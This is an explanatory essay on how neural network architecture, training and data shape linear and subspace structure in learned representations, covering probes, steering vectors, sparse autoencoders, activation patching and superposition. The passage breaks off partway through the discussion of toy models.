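# Inductive biases toward subspaces in neural networks: how architecture shapes learned representations

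## Subspaces, directions and inductive bias

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, and any such list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Researchers have repeatedly found flat structure among these points. Whether a text is in French or English, or whether a film review is favourable, often corresponds to position along one straight line. Other properties occupy a plane or some other flat region of few dimensions. This structure appears during training without anyone designing it, and researchers disagree about why. Some credit the network's architecture, some the training algorithm, some the data, and some the limited number of dimensions available. Others doubt that flat structure is as common as the best-known examples suggest.

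### How a transformer uses vectors

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every later layer adds its output to this vector, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at a given layer is an activation, and the space of possible activations is activation space, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

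Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number (a "neuron") through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Apart from a step that rescales the vector, both kinds of layer take their input from the stream through one linear map and add their output back through another. Because these maps are linear and a head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, whatever the head adds to the stream lies in a subspace of at most that many dimensions, even before training. Training determines which subspace the head uses and what it adds there.

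After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The score of a candidate token is the dot product of its vector with the final activation: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities. If λ(x) is the final activation for a context x, and γ(y) the unembedding vector of token y, then

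P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

### Directions, subspaces and projection

Suppose activation space has three dimensions and one activation is h = (5, 5, 2). A direction is a line through the origin, which a vector of length one can represent. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) represents a direction that tracks how French the text is. The dot product h · u = 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 is the strength of that property in h. Multiplying u by 7 gives (4.2, 5.6, 0), the projection of h onto the direction, which is the point on the line nearest to h.

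Now let v = (−0.8, 0.6, 0) track formality. Since u · v = −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, the two directions are orthogonal (at right angles). The formality reading of h is −1. Adding 2u to h raises the French reading from 7 to 9 and leaves formality at −1. If formality lay along w = (0, 1, 0) instead, where u · w = 0.8, the same addition would raise its reading from 5 to 6.6. Together u and v span the plane of points whose third coordinate is zero. This plane is a subspace, a flat region through the origin, and the projection of h onto it is (5, 5, 0). A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but a network can store more than d features along nearly orthogonal directions, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

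The right angle in this example depends on a choice of coordinates that the training objective does not determine. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the objective depends on the final activations only through the softmax probabilities. If we double the first coordinate of every final activation and halve the first coordinate of every unembedding vector, all the token scores stay the same. But u becomes (1.2, 0.8, 0) and v becomes (−1.6, 0.6, 0), and their dot product is −1.44. This change still maps lines to lines and planes to planes, but the two directions are no longer orthogonal. Any claim about angles between features therefore needs a reason for choosing one way of measuring angles over another.

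### Inductive bias and its possible sources

An inductive bias is a learner's preference for some solutions over others that the training data alone does not dictate. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) retells his argument that consistency with the training examples is never enough to pick out one generalisation, and that a learner which only reproduced its examples could predict nothing new. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) fit a straight line but also infinitely many curves, so a learner that picks the line has a preference that did not come from the points. Training also leaves a network's internal geometry open, since networks with identical outputs could store a property along a line, around a ring or in scattered clumps. A bias toward subspaces is a tendency to end up with the flat arrangement, which here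 is the line.

Researchers usually look first to architecture as the source of inductive bias, with some reason, since convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, learn to classify pictures from less data than plain MLPs do. But in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that much of the difference between architectures can disappear when their starting weights and learning rates are tuned. They trained 430 models of four types using meta-learning, which does this tuning on many related tasks, and compared them with networks that started from random weights. One task was to infer a logical rule from five labelled images. The four architectures averaged between 63.5% and 71.7% accuracy from random starts, and between 82.3% and 85.8% from tuned starts. All four still failed badly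 on tasks far from those they had practised. The experiment measured accuracy, not geometry, so it gives reason not to credit architecture by default but provides little evidence about subspaces.

The optimiser, the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights, is another candidate. Engineers have mostly chosen optimisers for speed. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the choice also affects the kind of solution training reaches, so two optimisers could produce different representations from the same architecture and dataset.

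A shortage of dimensions could also push a network to use them economically. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2021) calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. This pressure is hard to attribute to architecture or data alone, because engineers choose the width of the stream while the number of things worth storing depends on the data.

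Structure in the data, by contrast, is not an inductive bias. If a property already varies along a line in the world, a network could reproduce that line without any bias toward lines. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (March 2026) offers some support for this explanation, concluding that much of the elaborate geometry in trained models can come from ordinary linear storage that recovers structure inherent in the data.

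### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that networks represent features as directions has a name, the linear representation hypothesis, and several meanings. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form that made it popular. A feature, roughly, is a property of the input that the network represents and can use, though they admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to come by. A representation is linear, in their sense, if each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ and the features present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on produce the sum

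x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The features themselves may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

Whether a network appears to represent a feature linearly can then depend a good deal on how the feature is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer that researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that used its activations to identify stones as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers instead labeled each stone as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

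Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two claims about how many of the features that networks use are directions. The weak form says some or many are, and the strong form says all or the vast majority are. Smith regards the weak form as well supported and the strong form as much more speculative, since confirming any number of directions leaves open what else a network contains. One firm counterexample would refute the claim that all features are directions, but would barely weaken the claim that the vast majority are. Lee and colleagues observe that no counterexample can refute the weak form, because its defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". They propose to fix the model, layer, feature and dataset in advance, and to call the feature linearly represented if some matrix W and offset b make the average error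 of the prediction Wh + b fall below a stated tolerance. This makes the hypothesis testable, but splits it into many narrower claims.

Park and colleagues split the hypothesis along another line, by what a linear representation is supposed to do:

- In the subspace form, the differences between matched pairs such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line.
- In the measurement form, a linear function of the activation predicts the property.
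- In the intervention form, adding a suitable vector to the activation changes that property and leaves others alone.

Veitch remarked in a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that these have no obvious connection with one another. At the final layer the softmax supplies one. Suppose γ(queen) − γ(king) = αg, where g is a gender direction common to all such pairs and α is a positive number. Dividing one softmax probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

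log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α(λ · g),

so the subspace direction g also measures the property. Intervention needs a vector l with l · g > 0 and with l · z = 0 for the direction z of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as the choice between English and French. Adding l to λ then raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of French over English where they were.

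In general g and l are different vectors, but they coincide under a measure of angle that makes independently varying concepts orthogonal. For their experiments on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, Park and colleagues estimated such a measure from the covariance of the unembedding vectors. Lee and colleagues note that the proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and nobody has explained the mismatch. The experimental support for orthogonality has weakened, because even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space of thousands of dimensions.

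### "Linear" does not mean "one-dimensional"

The 2022 definition conflated two claims, as Chris Olah, who co-wrote it, later acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that each feature occupies a single dimension. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that the representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations, and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. A feature can satisfy the second claim and still need several dimensions, for example when its values lie around a ring in a plane. Olah considers the second claim much more important, because most methods could adapt to features of several dimensions, while a failure of addition and scaling would reopen basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey,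 Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats the first claim as already refuted. The older linear subspace hypothesis, which *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) takes up, holds that all of a model's information about a concept such as singular versus plural lies in some linear subspace, which can have any dimension.

Some one-dimensional features also break the scaling rule. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes "value-coding" features, for which position along a direction gives a coordinate, such as latitude. Doubling a latitude gives a different place rather than a stronger presence of the same one.

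### Three tools that depend on the geometry

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. For a yes-or-no property, it computes w · h + b and checks the sign. This requires only that a flat boundary separate the two classes, which is a fairly weak assumption. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) stresses that classes can be separable this way without any consistent direction leading from one to the other. A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. A probe for French could also pick up gender if the French texts in its training sample were mostly about men.

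A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to activations to change a model's behaviour. It is often the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Steering assumes more than probing does, because the same displacement has to work from many starting points and leave other properties roughly unchanged. Any other difference between the two sets of prompts can contaminate the vector, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out. A steering vector is also a different mathematical object from a probe, although both are stored as lists of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows this by changing coordinates. If the first coordinate of every activation doubles, the first entry of a steering vector has to double too, while the first entry of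 a probe has to halve to give the same reading.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions without a researcher first naming a property. It is a small two-layer network. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, nearly all zero, and the decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training penalises poor reconstruction and too many nonzero strengths. The method assumes that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which is the additive formula of *Toy Models of Superposition* with most of the strengths at zero. Smith, who works on SAEs, thinks they can be useful even if the strong form of the hypothesis is false, but probably only if the weak form and superposition both hold.

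### What is in dispute

Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of them assume the hypothesis to justify one of these tools and do not test it. This is safe only if flat structure is dependable, which depends on what produces it. If linear wiring and the softmax produce it, a probing method that works on one transformer should work on the next, whatever its training text, though the directions would need to be fitted again. The main concern would then be a new architecture. If the training data produces it, the same method could succeed on common facts and fail on rare ones, or stop working when the mix of text changes. If the optimiser plays a large part, a change made to the training recipe for unrelated reasons could alter the result.

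The extent of the flat structure also matters, because a tool that finds only directions will return directions even where the network uses something curved, and its user may not notice what it missed. Developers also keep replacing the models under study with new ones that have their own activation spaces. Experiments that support the hypothesis in one model do not guarantee that it holds in another with different data or architecture.

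## How a bias toward a subspace is tested

Suppose a researcher finds that a transformer stores grammatical number (singular or plural) along a line in activation space. A bias in training may explain the line, but the data may also have allowed no other workable arrangement, the line may have existed before training, or the researcher's method may only be able to detect lines. To demonstrate a bias, the researcher has to identify another arrangement that the same network could have learned from the same data, and show that training favoured the line.

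### Giving the network a choice

Nobody can work out the alternatives in advance for ordinary text, so the clearest tests use artificial data. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step every process emits a symbol, and the five symbols together form a single token, one of 432, with nothing to mark its parts. To predict the next token well, a network has to track what can be inferred about each process from past tokens, which takes two numbers per process.

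The network could store this information in a factored or a joint form. A factored representation gives each process its own plane at right angles to the others, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint representation tracks all combinations of hidden states together and takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. In general, if process n has a hidden state of dₙ dimensions, the two forms need

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)
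joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

Both numbers follow from the generator, before any training takes place.

When the processes are independent, factored and joint representations allow equally good predictions, so a network may factor only to use fewer dimensions. Shai and colleagues therefore added noise by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. Because a real token carries information about all five processes and a random one carries none, an observer who can't tell them apart ends up with beliefs about the processes that depend on one another. A factored representation can't record these dependencies as a joint one can, so factoring now makes predictions worse. The transformers still factored early in training and added dimensions only later.

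The network must also have enough dimensions to represent the alternative. In the main experiments, the residual stream had 120 dimensions, too few for the joint form, so the network might have learned the factored form only because the joint form didn't fit. Runs with 480 dimensions gave similar results and are better evidence of a bias toward the factored form.

The noise experiment depends on tracking the geometry throughout training, because the final state mostly reflects what the loss rewards, while earlier states show which solution the network reached first. A small number of dimensions early on is weak evidence by itself, since a network that has learned only part of its task may also use few dimensions. Shai and colleagues could also compare how the variance spread across dimensions with the spread expected from a factored representation.

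To find the source of a preference, researchers keep the data fixed and swap part of the network. Shai and colleagues trained two older recurrent architectures on the same sequences, and these also came closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, though less sharply. Attention is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the data, the optimiser and everything the architectures have in common remain possible causes. A narrower test changes only the readout, the last step that turns activations into predictions. If flat structure weakens when another function replaces the softmax, the softmax was helping to produce it.

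### Untrained networks as a baseline

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from AI research, in which probes and other tools find plausible structure in networks with random weights. It recommends repeating the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network and computing

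p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than this baseline only in the middle layers. In another experiment, on a small language model called Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, and passing them through layers with random weights lowered it only to about 0.38. The trained layers did clearly better than the random ones by the end of the network, but the token embeddings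 already contained much of the information about location.

Training did not create structure that also appears in a network with random weights, but the architecture may have. An attention head, for example, writes to a subspace of limited dimension even before training. Some of the structure may also come from the input, since information about individual words can survive a pass through random layers. Comparing a trained network with a random copy therefore helps to identify what training added, but does not show whether the rest came from the architecture or the input.

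### Measuring dimension and overlap

To compare a network with a prediction of 10 or 242 dimensions, researchers need a way to count the dimensions it uses. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along these directions, from largest to smallest, the first k directions explain the share

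CEV(k) = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where CEV stands for cumulative explained variance. The effective dimension is the smallest k for which this share reaches a threshold, usually 95%. With variances of 6, 3, 0.7 and 0.3, the shares are 60%, 90%, 97% and 100%, so the effective dimension is 3. The prediction needs the same treatment as the network. The joint representation has 242 dimensions, but 95% of its variance fits in 135. Variance is also only a rough guide to importance, because a network can rely on a direction along which its activations hardly vary.

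Counting dimensions does not show whether each process has a separate subspace. To find the subspace for one process, Shai and colleagues varied that process while holding the other four fixed, subtracted the average activation and applied PCA. They could do this because they controlled the generator. Researchers have no list of the true factors behind ordinary text, so they need methods that find subspaces without one.

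The next step is to compare the subspaces in pairs. Let the columns of Q_A and Q_B be orthonormal bases (vectors of length one at right angles to each other) for subspaces A and B, and let k be the smaller of the two dimensions. Then

overlap(A, B) = ‖Q_Aᵀ Q_B‖² / k,

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. For two lines this is the squared cosine of the angle between them. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other.

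A low overlap is less impressive than it looks. Take two subspaces of k dimensions with random orientations in a space of d dimensions. On average, the second captures a fraction k/d of the squared length of any given vector, because no direction is special. The k basis vectors of the first subspace each contribute k/d, for a total of k²/d, and dividing by k leaves

expected overlap = k/d.

Two random planes in 120 dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/120, or about 0.017, so an overlap of that size in a trained network is what chance would produce. Better evidence of a bias toward orthogonal subspaces would be an overlap consistently below k/d, the expected value for random k-dimensional subspaces in d dimensions, or a fall from a higher starting point. Shai and colleagues found that the subspaces of their five processes overlapped substantially before training and that the overlap dropped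 during training for all ten pairs, though only in the first two principal components of each.

They also checked whether the effective dimensions of the five subspaces added up to the effective dimension of all five together, and treated a match as a sign of orthogonality. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a match shows that the subspaces are independent, meaning that each meets the span of the others only at the origin, but does little to constrain the angles between them. For example, two lines at 45 degrees to each other span a plane, so their dimensions add up (1 + 1 = 2), but their overlap is 0.5.

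Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, showed how easily orthogonality can mislead. Park and colleagues had found orthogonal vectors among hierarchical concepts, such as the vector for "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal". Golechha and colleagues reran the method and found the same geometry for categories filled with unrelated objects, and for an unembedding matrix that had never been trained. They also found that the vectors for joy were nearly orthogonal to those for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

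Their first reason is that the method "whitens" the space, rescaling it so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions, which tends to push the vectors for different tokens toward right angles. The second is that the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero and typically differs from it by only about 1/√n. This is the k/d baseline for k = 1. In the model they studied, n was 2,048, so a typical cosine would be about 0.02. Their criticism does not apply directly to the five-process experiment, which used no whitening and started with high overlap. It does mean that reports of near-orthogonal features should include a comparison with random or untrained ones.

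### What probes can and cannot find

Ordinary linear probes read a property along a single direction. To measure how many dimensions a property needs, Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, used rank-constrained probes. These first project the activations R onto d dimensions with a matrix Π_d and then try to predict the property from what is left. The dimension of the property is the smallest d for which

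accuracy from R − accuracy from Π_d R ≤ α,

with α set to 0.05. In BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions, part of speech needed between 4 and 10. As a control, Hernandez and Andreas gave each word an arbitrary tag in place of its part of speech. The control needed 128 or 256 dimensions in every layer after the word embeddings.

Therefore, not every labelling of words can be recovered from a low-dimensional subspace. But the comparison does not establish a bias. Arbitrary tags depend on the identity of each word, and there are far more words than parts of speech, so the control would probably need more dimensions in any reasonable representation. A low number of dimensions also does not show how the property is arranged inside its subspace. After the projection, Hernandez and Andreas used a small neural network as the classifier. Linear classifiers did slightly worse, and Hernandez and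 Andreas took this as a sign that the encodings were low-dimensional but nonlinear.

A failed linear probe can also mislead, as in the well-known case of the Othello network. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a network trained only to predict legal moves. Nonlinear probes could reconstruct the board from its activations but linear probes could not, which suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) compared the two kinds of probe layer by layer in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Nonlinear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with accuracy reaching 98.7%, compared with 62–75% for linear probes. Always guessing each square's most common state would have given 62%.

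The linear probes exceeded 99% accuracy once the labels were "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent). Because the players alternate, a disc's colour depends on both its label and whose turn it is. If we write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 meaning black. A linear function cannot compute that product but a nonlinear probe can, so the representation looked nonlinear when the probes were trained to predict colour.

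High accuracy alone would not show that the network uses these directions, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the activations. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction at every layer. The network's moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. This is good evidence that the network represents the board linearly, but a weaker test of bias. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, determining whether a move is legal requires only knowing whose disc is whose, so the task favours "mine" and "yours" over colour. The experiment also did not compare this linear arrangement with another arrangement of "mine" and "yours" that would have served equally well.

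### Interventions and the patching illusion

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests use more directly. The researcher runs a network on two inputs, A and B, and copies part of the activation from A into the run on B. If h_A and h_B are the activations and v is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v.

The result matches A along v and still matches B in every direction orthogonal to v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to search for a direction, or a subspace of several dimensions, for which this swap changes the output as intended. Researchers often score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer that their hypothesis predicts.

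DAS searches only for flat subspaces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps between them can be nonlinear and arbitrarily complex. Restricting the search to flat subspaces therefore makes a match informative, but because DAS assumes flatness, a high score alone cannot show that the network tends to store information in flat subspaces rather than curved ones.

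Even within flat subspaces, a successful patch can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch works only if the activations for the two inputs differ along v and a change along v can affect the output. A search can meet both conditions by adding together two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect downstream. The other is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but stays constant on real inputs.

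Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which gives x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the diagonal between the first two units:

1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0).
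2. The readings along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, which differ only because the disconnected unit differs.
3. Adding (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network behaves as if its input had changed to 5, although the unit that normally carries the signal still holds 1. The patch has switched on a normally silent unit by using variation in another unit that has no effect on the output.

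Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the right way to complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bottle of milk to" is "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that records which name came first, and measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the patch reverses the preference on average.

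| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP layer seems to hold the position of the names, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, has no such effect. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also removes most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passes this test. MLP layers are especially prone to this problem because they have many more neurons than outputs. In GPT-2 Small, at least three quarters of the dimensions in the space of neuron activations are disconnected.

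In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary in whatever directions the inputs move them, and that there is no reason to expect a genuine representation to exclude directions that later layers ignore. In the three-unit network, even the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine, has a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues calculate that without this part, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5.

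That calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than the length of one that the patching formula requires. Rescaling it to length one makes the output 5 again. Either way, the example cannot settle the dispute, because the network has only one output. Removing the disconnected part of any direction that affects that output, including the misleading diagonal, leaves the same line.

The objections to the GPT-2 evidence are more persuasive. Wu and colleagues interpret an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, in a model that solves the task more than 90% of the time. They also note that if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, Makelov and colleagues' measure would show a reduction of about 50%, though the model's answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one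 that shifts the preference halfway still matters. In a second set of experiments, on factual recall, they fitted each direction to one pair of facts and did not test it on others. Wu and colleagues would not expect such directions to generalise.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name position and got an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Although the groups disagree about what to call the result, DAS can find a direction that changes the output but that the network does not normally use. A claim that training produced the subspace therefore needs further checks, such as testing new examples, patching the whole component, and patching without the disconnected part.

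### Which changes of coordinates matter

All of these measures depend on coordinates, some much more than others. Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about representations is incomplete without a statement of which coordinate changes leave it true. Any invertible linear change preserves the exact dimension of a subspace and whether two subspaces share a line. Only rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling of the whole space preserve effective dimension, overlap and right angles. Lengths, including the size of a steering vector, change even under uniform rescaling.

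The choice is only partly up to the researcher, because some changes of coordinates leave the network's behaviour unchanged. One case was rescaling the final activations and the unembedding vectors in opposite ways, and another occurs in attention. An attention head turns each token's activation into a query vector q and a key vector k, and the dot product q · k determines how much one token attends to another. If q = (1, 1) and two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the keys are orthogonal and the dot products are 2 and 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving the first coordinate of every key changes the query to (2, 1) and the keys to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). The dot products are still 2 and 0, so the network computes the same function, but the cosine between the keys has changed from 0 to −0.6.

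The angle between two keys is therefore not a property of the function that the network computes. Many transformers use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates according to a token's place in the text. These rule out some changes of this kind, but each pair can still be stretched by its own factor, so the angles remain arbitrary. As a result, KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys with high cosine similarity to others, could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much the attention scores would change, on average, if one key replaced the other, which gives the same result for both sets of weights.

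The same change of coordinates does not affect the residual stream, so it does not undermine the overlaps that Shai and colleagues measured there. Researchers therefore need to state where in the network they measured.

One might object that the angles in the weights that training produces are real, even if other weights could do the same job. Yao and colleagues accept this, but then a claim about those angles applies only to one trained network. The objection is especially strong here because a bias is a tendency of training to choose some solutions over others, possibly including others that compute the same function. To show such a tendency in angles, researchers would have to find the same angles in repeated training runs from different random starting weights.

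## The case that linear wiring makes features into directions

Transformer layers read the residual stream through matrices, so each neuron in an MLP layer responds to the dot product of the stream with its own weight vector. A single neuron can therefore pick out a feature that lies along a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls such features "linearly accessible" and gives two more reasons to expect them. First, a simple layer produces directions, because a neuron that compares the stream with a template responds more strongly the better the match, and adds its response to the stream along a fixed vector. Second, directions may reduce the training data needed, since a layer that learns to use a direction in one context can use it in others.

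The argument is stronger when many layers need the same feature. Every later neuron can read the feature with one dot product if it has a fixed direction, but would need extra neurons to decode it if its values were stored in scattered clusters. On this view, the architecture of every transformer favors directions, whatever text it is trained on.

This argument is about efficiency, because a whole MLP layer can read information that no single neuron can. Let a and b be the readings along two directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the outputs of two neurons that compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) add up to |a − b|, the size of the difference between the readings. No direction in the layer's input represents this quantity, but the layer can write it along a direction in its output. The wiring therefore allows nonlinear representations, but reading them requires some neurons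 and a layer of processing. Elhage and colleagues describe nonlinear representations as possible but generally inefficient.

### What attention heads fix

An attention head can write only to a small subspace of the residual stream, with 64 of the 768 dimensions in the version of GPT-2 that *Talking Heads* (2024) examines. But each layer of this model has 12 heads, and 12 × 64 = 768, so the heads of one layer can together write anywhere in the stream. An MLP layer can do so alone. A head can also pass on a feature stored around a ring without straightening it, because a linear map can take a ring to an ellipse.

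Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured from the weights of seven language models how the subspaces of different components line up after training. If one component writes to the stream through a matrix W and a later one reads through a matrix R, their coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For two single directions, C is the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign. Randomly oriented weights give an average C² of exactly 1/d in a stream of d dimensions, and untrained networks sit at this level. In the trained models, 70–89% of head pairs differed significantly from it. Some heads wrote where later heads read, while others avoided each other. In Pythia, a family of models with published training checkpoints, the strongly coupled pairs appeared within the first thousand steps and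 the avoidant pairs later.

Wang then pooled the coefficients of all heads to find a plane that matters for induction, the ability to repeat the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Deleting the plane from the stream removed 82–96% of this ability in six models. Each head could use at least 64 dimensions, so training had made induction depend on far fewer dimensions than the architecture allowed. The deletion shows that the models needed the plane, though the plane may not contain the whole mechanism.

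*Talking Heads* had found that heads known to interact do not reliably score higher than random heads, and it found their connections only by splitting each head's matrix into single-direction parts. The two results are compatible, because if most pairs in a trained model already differ from chance, a random head from the same model is a hard baseline to beat. Sharing is also uneven. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that heads that attend to the previous token read from slightly overlapping subspaces but write to largely different ones.

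### Rotary planes

Rotary position encoding fixes something more specific, because each pair of query or key coordinates that it rotates forms a plane with its own speed of rotation. According to *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), the fastest plane turns by one radian per token and the slowest by a tiny fraction of that. If q and k are the parts of a query and a key that lie in one such plane, φ is the angle between them before rotation, θ is the angle of rotation per token and p is the distance between the tokens, the plane contributes

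‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos(φ + θp)

to the attention score. For example, with lengths of 2 and 3, φ = 0 and θ = 0.1, the contribution is 6 at distance zero, about 5.3 at five tokens and close to −6 at 31 tokens. Only the distance matters, so the head can apply the same pattern anywhere in the text.

The planes exist before training, but the model learns how to use them during training. In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) studied Phi-1, a small model that rotates 32 of the 64 coordinates in each head and leaves the rest to match content regardless of position. The largest values in its queries and keys were concentrated in planes that turn too slowly to complete a circle within the model's context of 2,048 tokens. Plane 10 just completes one, turning 6.38 radians over that distance (a full circle is 6.28), and the largest values rise sharply between planes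 10 and 11. Jonasson's explanation is that a slow plane can lower the score of distant tokens without the score returning to its starting value. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Llama-2-7B, whose architectures differ from Phi-1's, showed the same pattern.

Here the architecture clearly supplies subspaces, which training then uses selectively. However, the rotation applies only to queries and keys, which are temporary results inside a head, so it doesn't give the features in the residual stream any particular shape.

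### Why scarce dimensions spread directions apart

Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to study what happens when a network has more features than dimensions. The input x is a list of n features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

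h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. Training reduces the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

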